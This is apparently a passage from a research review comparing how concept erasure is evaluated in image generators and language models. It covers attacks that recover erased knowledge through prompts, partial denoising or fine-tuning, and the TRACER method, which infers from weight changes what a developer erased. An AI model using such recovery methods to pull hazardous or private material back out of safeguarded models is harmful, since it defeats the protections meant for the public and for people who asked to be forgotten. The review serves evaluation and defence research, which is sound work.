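| Use several unlike probes | May 2025, Lu and colleagues | February 2024, Lynch and colleagues | Text first |
| Check that the attack does not teach the target | 2023, Pham, Marshall and colleagues | September 2024, Łucki and colleagues | Images first, no sign of influence |
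| Measure damage to closely related material | March 2023, Gandikota and colleagues | Early 2024, TOFU | Images first, no sign of influence |
| Examine what the model produces instead | May 2025, Lu and colleagues | October 2024, the ELM paper | Text first, with researchers in common |
| Compare with a model that never saw the data | 2023, Pham, Marshall and colleagues | Early 2024, TOFU | Both from older unlearning research |
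| Try to bring the material back by further training | Late 2024, Suriyakumar and colleagues | Early 2024, Lynch and colleagues | Text first |

### What the citations show

Citations are the most direct evidence of influence, though researchers can pick up an idea without citing it. In the related-work section of the WMDP paper, Li and colleagues discuss earlier attempts to unlearn single facts, gender, harmful behaviour and fictional universes, but cite nothing on erasing concepts from image generators. Lynch and colleagues cite no such work in their main text either. Their tests build on language-model research, including work on jailbreaks, probes for hidden knowledge and how easily fine-tuning undoes safety training.

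Łucki and colleagues cite only one study of erasure in image generators, *Unlearning or Concealment?* (Sen Sharma, Sarkar and colleagues, 2024). They cite neither ESD nor the attack by Pham, Marshall and colleagues. They mention the one study in a single sentence, to support testing with full access to a model. Their paper and the image study both first appeared in September 2024, so the image study can hardly have shaped their language-model experiments. They write that known jailbreaks inspired most of their attacks.

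They also credit earlier work on text. In 2019, four years before anyone broke ESD, Gonen and Goldberg showed that methods meant to remove gender bias from word embeddings only hid it.

Influence is easier to see in who worked on what. Gandikota and Bau adapted ESD's objective to language models in ELM, and Gandikota then helped Che and colleagues attack ELM and seven other unlearning methods. Niv Cohen worked on the first attack on image erasure and later on the study of networks small enough to read. The two literatures have also grown closer. Some surveys have covered text and image models together since 2024, and *Multimodal Unlearning Across Vision, Language, Video, and Audio* (Sarwar, Roy Dipta and colleagues, 2026) puts all four kinds of model into one framework.

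### The image study that Łucki and colleagues cited

Sen Sharma and colleagues tested ESD-x, ESD-u, Concept Ablation and SDD on Stable Diffusion 1.4. SDD trains a model to predict the same noise when prompted with the concept's name as it does without a prompt. The researchers began each picture with the original model and finished it with one of the erased models, as Lu and colleagues later did. The two stages totalled 100 denoising steps.

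When ESD-u finished pictures that the original model had started, nudity returned once the original model had run about 9% of the steps. When the original model ran 25% of the steps, Van Gogh's style returned with ESD-x, and dragons in the style of the illustrator Greg Rutkowski returned with Concept Ablation. The pictures that SDD finished stayed free of nudity.

Sen Sharma and colleagues attribute the failures to the training objective. An erasure method changes the noise that the network predicts when the prompt names the concept, but the objective does not require $I(\theta; C)$, the mutual information between the weights $\theta$ and the concept $C$, to fall. The prompt loses its link to the concept, but the network can still draw the concept if something other than the prompt starts the image. About a month later, Deeb and Roger used the same quantity, $I(\theta; C)$, to define removal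 in language models.

A half-finished picture can already reveal the concept being tested, so the researchers looked for the point at which this happens. They fine-tuned two copies of Stable Diffusion on photographs of flowers, leaving desert roses out of one copy's data. That copy began to draw a recognisable desert rose once the original model had run about 55% of the steps. Recovery at 9% or 25% comes well before this point, which supports their reading. However, they measured the threshold on only one flower. A painter's colours and composition may appear much earlier, in which case 25% of the steps might be enough to reveal the style.

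The study also introduced two scores that are hard to rely on. It defines a high Concept Confidence Score for forgetting as success, yet the researchers take ESD-u's score of 0.80 on one nudity prompt as a sign that nudity persists. SDD, which they judge successful, scored between 0.58 and 0.98 on such prompts, while ESD-u scored between 0.62 and 0.80. Because the score doesn't separate the successful method from the failed one, it adds little, and the finding rests mainly on the example pictures.

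The test has held up better than one might expect from the study's own numbers. In October 2026, Deng, Li and colleagues applied the test to newer erasers designed to resist adversarial prompts and found that the erased concept was still recoverable (*No Concept Escapes the Audit*). They point out that many erasers change mainly the text encoder or the cross-attention layers. In Stable Diffusion 1.5, the matrices that compute cross-attention's keys and values hold only 2.23% of the denoising network's parameters.

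Their own eraser, AVCE, also edits the self-attention layers. They report that it improved the audit scores 3.84-fold over the strongest alternative. But AVCE uses signals from this kind of audit during training, so a good result on the same audit is weaker evidence than one on an attack it never trained against.

### Where language-model researchers were first

In 2023, Pham, Marshall and colleagues left fine-tuning out of their attack because they thought it would restore a concept trivially. That objection is fair for fine-tuning on pictures of the concept, but not for fine-tuning on other data. Language-model researchers began testing the second kind earlier than image-model researchers, perhaps because they already knew that training on a few harmless examples could undo a chatbot's safety training. In late 2024, Suriyakumar and colleagues reported that such fine-tuning could bring back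 erased concepts in image models. George, Dasaraju and colleagues then found in *The Illusion of Unlearning* (2025) that erased concepts returned even when the fine-tuning used general or unrelated prompts.

Łucki and colleagues' definition of failure accounts for reteaching. They consider unlearning to have failed if someone can recover substantial accuracy without changing the weights, or by training on data that has little or no mutual information with the target. They fine-tuned on ordinary Wikipedia articles as well as harmless biology text. Their standard is stricter than that of the early image studies, which ran the attack first and checked for reteaching separately.

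Testing beyond the training prompts also began partly in text research. Lynch and colleagues list four earlier studies that tried to recover unlearned material by adding context to the prompt, the oldest from 2022, before ESD. Image researchers are still finding new ways for erased concepts to reappear. *You Can't Have It Both Ways* (2026) describes a model edited to erase horses that still draws one when prompted for a jockey at a racetrack. The paper attributes both this leak and the damage to neighbouring concepts to the fact that related concepts occupy overlapping regions of the network's activations. An edit that spares the neighbours therefore tends to leave the target recoverable.

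Image researchers measured such damage early. When Gandikota and colleagues erased one object, they checked nine others. But the practice didn't spread far. Two years later, *Holistic Unlearning Benchmark* (2025) still criticized most evaluations for checking only whether the target was gone and whether picture quality had held up. Among language-model benchmarks, TOFU included questions about real people to test what a model had lost besides its knowledge of fictional authors.

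Image researchers began using several different kinds of probes more than a year after Lynch and colleagues ran their eight tests, and the practice has since spread. Pham, Nguyen and colleagues, for example, adopted Lu and colleagues' distinction between avoidance and destruction. They tested their erasure methods with adversarial prompts for nudity, prompts that describe the video-game character Mario without naming him, and added noise for celebrities.

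### What a model without the knowledge produces

The comparison with a model that never saw the data comes from the older work on deleting personal records, and both fields inherited it. Cho, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Reference-Specific Unlearning Metrics Can Hide the Truth*, turned it into one measure for both kinds of model, called FADE. For a prompt $c$, let $p_r$ be the output distribution of a model trained without the forget set, and $p_u$ that of the unlearned model. Then

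$$\text{FADE} = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_r}\left[\log\frac{p_r(x|c)}{p_u(x|c)}\right] + \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_u}\left[\log\frac{p_u(x|c)}{p_r(x|c)}\right]$$

Each model generates outputs, and FADE measures how much less probable those outputs are, on average, under the other model. Suppose there are only two possible answers, and the retrained model gives each a probability of 0.5 while the unlearned model gives them 0.9 and 0.1. FADE is then $0.51 + 0.37 = 0.88$. Identical distributions would score zero. Image probabilities require too much computation to calculate exactly, so for image generators Cho and colleagues estimate the difference from the two models' errors in predicting noise.

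Cho and colleagues trained image generators without any examples of a Van Gogh style and then asked for one. The models drew the wrong style, but it was consistent across training runs with different random seeds, with a lot of brown and blue and wavy backgrounds. ESD's images passed the usual test, since a classifier never recognised them as Van Gogh's style, but they varied in style or had hardly any. Lu and colleagues had interpreted the same variety in ESD's images as a sign of avoidance.

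For language models, Cho and colleagues found that TOFU's forget quality depends heavily on which wording of the right answer the test uses. After gradient ascent on two of the fictional authors, the logarithm of the p-value improved from −20.73 to −5.03, although the model was still reciting answers from the forget set word for word. When the test used the original wording instead of a paraphrase, the score fell to −31.05. Even the improved score was not a pass, because −5.03 corresponds to a p-value of about 0.00001, which means that the unlearned model still differed clearly from the retrained one by that test.

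On both the text and image benchmarks, many of the methods left the model further from the retrained one than it was before unlearning. This doesn't show that more knowledge remained, because a model that writes gibberish is also far from one that never learned the material. Because FADE compares outputs, a model could also score well on ordinary prompts and still hold the material in its weights.

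### How flawed tests spread

Some language models also accept pictures, and a developer might want one to forget a face or a landmark. Researchers who built tests for this could have borrowed from image erasure, but *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?* (Chew, Lu and colleagues, 2026) found that they mostly took their methods from text-only unlearning. Three of their habits caused problems.

The first practice was to test a model on the same examples used to unlearn the target. This may be adequate for a password, which is one exact string. But Tokyo Tower looks different from every angle, and a model can learn to fail on the training photographs while still recognising others. None of the eight earlier benchmarks that Chew and colleagues reviewed kept separate test examples for both the forget set and the retain set.

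Most benchmarks also taught the model invented facts and then removed them. Chew and colleagues found that this recently added knowledge collapsed within the first pass over the data, while knowledge from the original training faded much more slowly. Deeb and Roger had seen a similar difference in text-only models. Chew and colleagues offer a partial explanation. A developer can erase recently added facts at no cost by going back to the earlier weights. For original knowledge, let $\gamma$ be the required fall in the model's score on the target, and $D$ the resulting fall in its score on other concepts. Under certain assumptions, $D$ is always above zero and has a lower limit:

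$$D \ge \frac{\mu}{2}\left(\frac{\gamma}{K}\right)^2 - \varepsilon_0\left(\frac{\gamma}{K}\right)$$

Here $K$, $\mu$ and $\varepsilon_0$ are constants that depend on the model. Doubling the required forgetting quadruples the first term, so collateral damage grows quickly as erasure becomes more thorough. Real models may not meet the assumptions, but the result fits the damage that researchers keep finding.

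The last habit was to train every method with the same settings. At a learning rate of 0.00001, RMU clearly beat a method called KL Min, which seemed not to work at all, but at 0.00005 KL Min beat RMU by a wide margin.

Their own benchmark, GEMMU, has separate test examples, 139 real-world concepts and a search for the best settings for each method. It also tests each concept with and without a picture, which exposed a weakness in RMU. On Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct, RMU cut accuracy on one set of picture questions from 88.8% to 2.5%, but accuracy on the text-only versions fell only from 86.3% to 83.9%. Results were similar on the other model, LLaVA-1.5-7B. RMU seems to have kept the picture from triggering the knowledge, much as early image erasers kept a name from triggering a picture.

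GEMMU's overall ranking can hide damage to concepts a model was supposed to keep. It scores each method by subtracting the average score on the forget set from the average on the retain set. GradDiff ranked first on LLaVA, even though it reduced the model's accuracy on one kind of picture question about retained concepts from 72.3% to 48.5%. Gains on other kinds of question offset that loss in the overall score.

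### When erasure reveals its target

In all the tests so far, the tester knows what the developer tried to erase. An outsider may not know, and a list of people who asked for their faces to be removed is itself sensitive. Researchers in both fields have shown that unlearning can reveal such a list.

Language-model researchers were the first to report that unlearning leaves detectable traces. In *Unlearning Isn't Invisible*, posted in June 2025, Chen, Pal and colleagues (2026) found traces in a model's answers and internal activations. The traces appear even in answers to questions unrelated to the erased material. In *Identifying Unlearned Data in LLMs via Membership Inference Attacks*, Deepak, Mou and colleagues (2025) identified the individual examples a model had unlearned. Across 258 models and four unlearning methods, their best accuracy was 99%.

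The image version followed in October 2026, when *Your Unlearning Gives You Away* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduced TRACER. It needs the original weights, the edited weights and a long list of ordinary words, but it never generates an image. The algebra of UCE shows why this can work. When UCE erases a single name with the encoding $c$, every row of the change in a matrix is a multiple of the same vector, $c^\top M^{-1}$, so the edit contains information about which name was erased.

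TRACER combines the changes across the network into a matrix $G$ that records how strongly the edit acts in each direction. For a set of candidate words $S$, let $P_S$ be the projection onto the directions of those words. The share of the edit that they account for is

$$\phi(S) = \frac{\text{tr}(P_S\,G\,P_S)}{\text{tr}(G)}$$

If $G$ has strength 9 along one direction and 1 along another, and "church" lies along the first, then "church" accounts for 90% of the edit. TRACER's search takes seconds. It repeatedly adds the word that explains the most of the remaining edit, and uses a sharp drop in confidence to infer how many concepts the developer erased.

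An attacker can then aim a recovery attack at whatever the developer most wanted to hide. The method requires both sets of weights, which an attacker commonly has for edited versions of public models but not for a private service. Deng and colleagues' review of earlier work covers only image and video models, so the two fields again appear to have reached the same idea separately.

Retraining from scratch doesn't fully solve the problem either. *Unlearned but Not Forgotten* (2025) describes an attack that compares the original language model with one retrained without the deleted text. The retrained model may contain none of that text, but the differences between the two models help an attacker extract it from the original.

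### When suppression may be enough

Ren, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, question an assumption behind most of these lessons, that unlearning should remove something. They sort language-model methods by aim, classing gradient ascent and NPO as removal, and RMU and refusal training as suppression. They note growing evidence that the removal methods often behave like suppression, and they ask whether true removal is achievable, or even necessary. A privacy law may require it, but for harmful knowledge, they suggest, controlling the model's outputs may be enough.

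Li and colleagues' intended use of unlearning supports this view. They proposed it for models that stay on a company's servers. The public would use the unlearned model, while approved virologists and security professionals would use the unrestricted one. The company would deliberately keep the knowledge and restrict who can reach it.

But Li and colleagues claimed more than suppression. They wrote that an unlearned model would lack the hazardous knowledge even if someone jailbroke it. However RMU is classified, that claim is about what knowledge remains in the model, so tests with full access are a fair way to check it, and those tests showed it was wrong.

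Suppression also has to withstand whatever customers can do. Jang and colleagues recovered much of what ELM had hidden by changing only the prompt, so a closed service still needs tests with hostile prompts. If it sells fine-tuning, it also needs relearning tests, at least on the kinds of data customers may upload. Full-access tests remain useful to such a company as a warning, because knowledge still in the weights could come out through a prompt nobody has tried yet. They become essential if the company plans to publish the weights, since it can't recall them afterwards.
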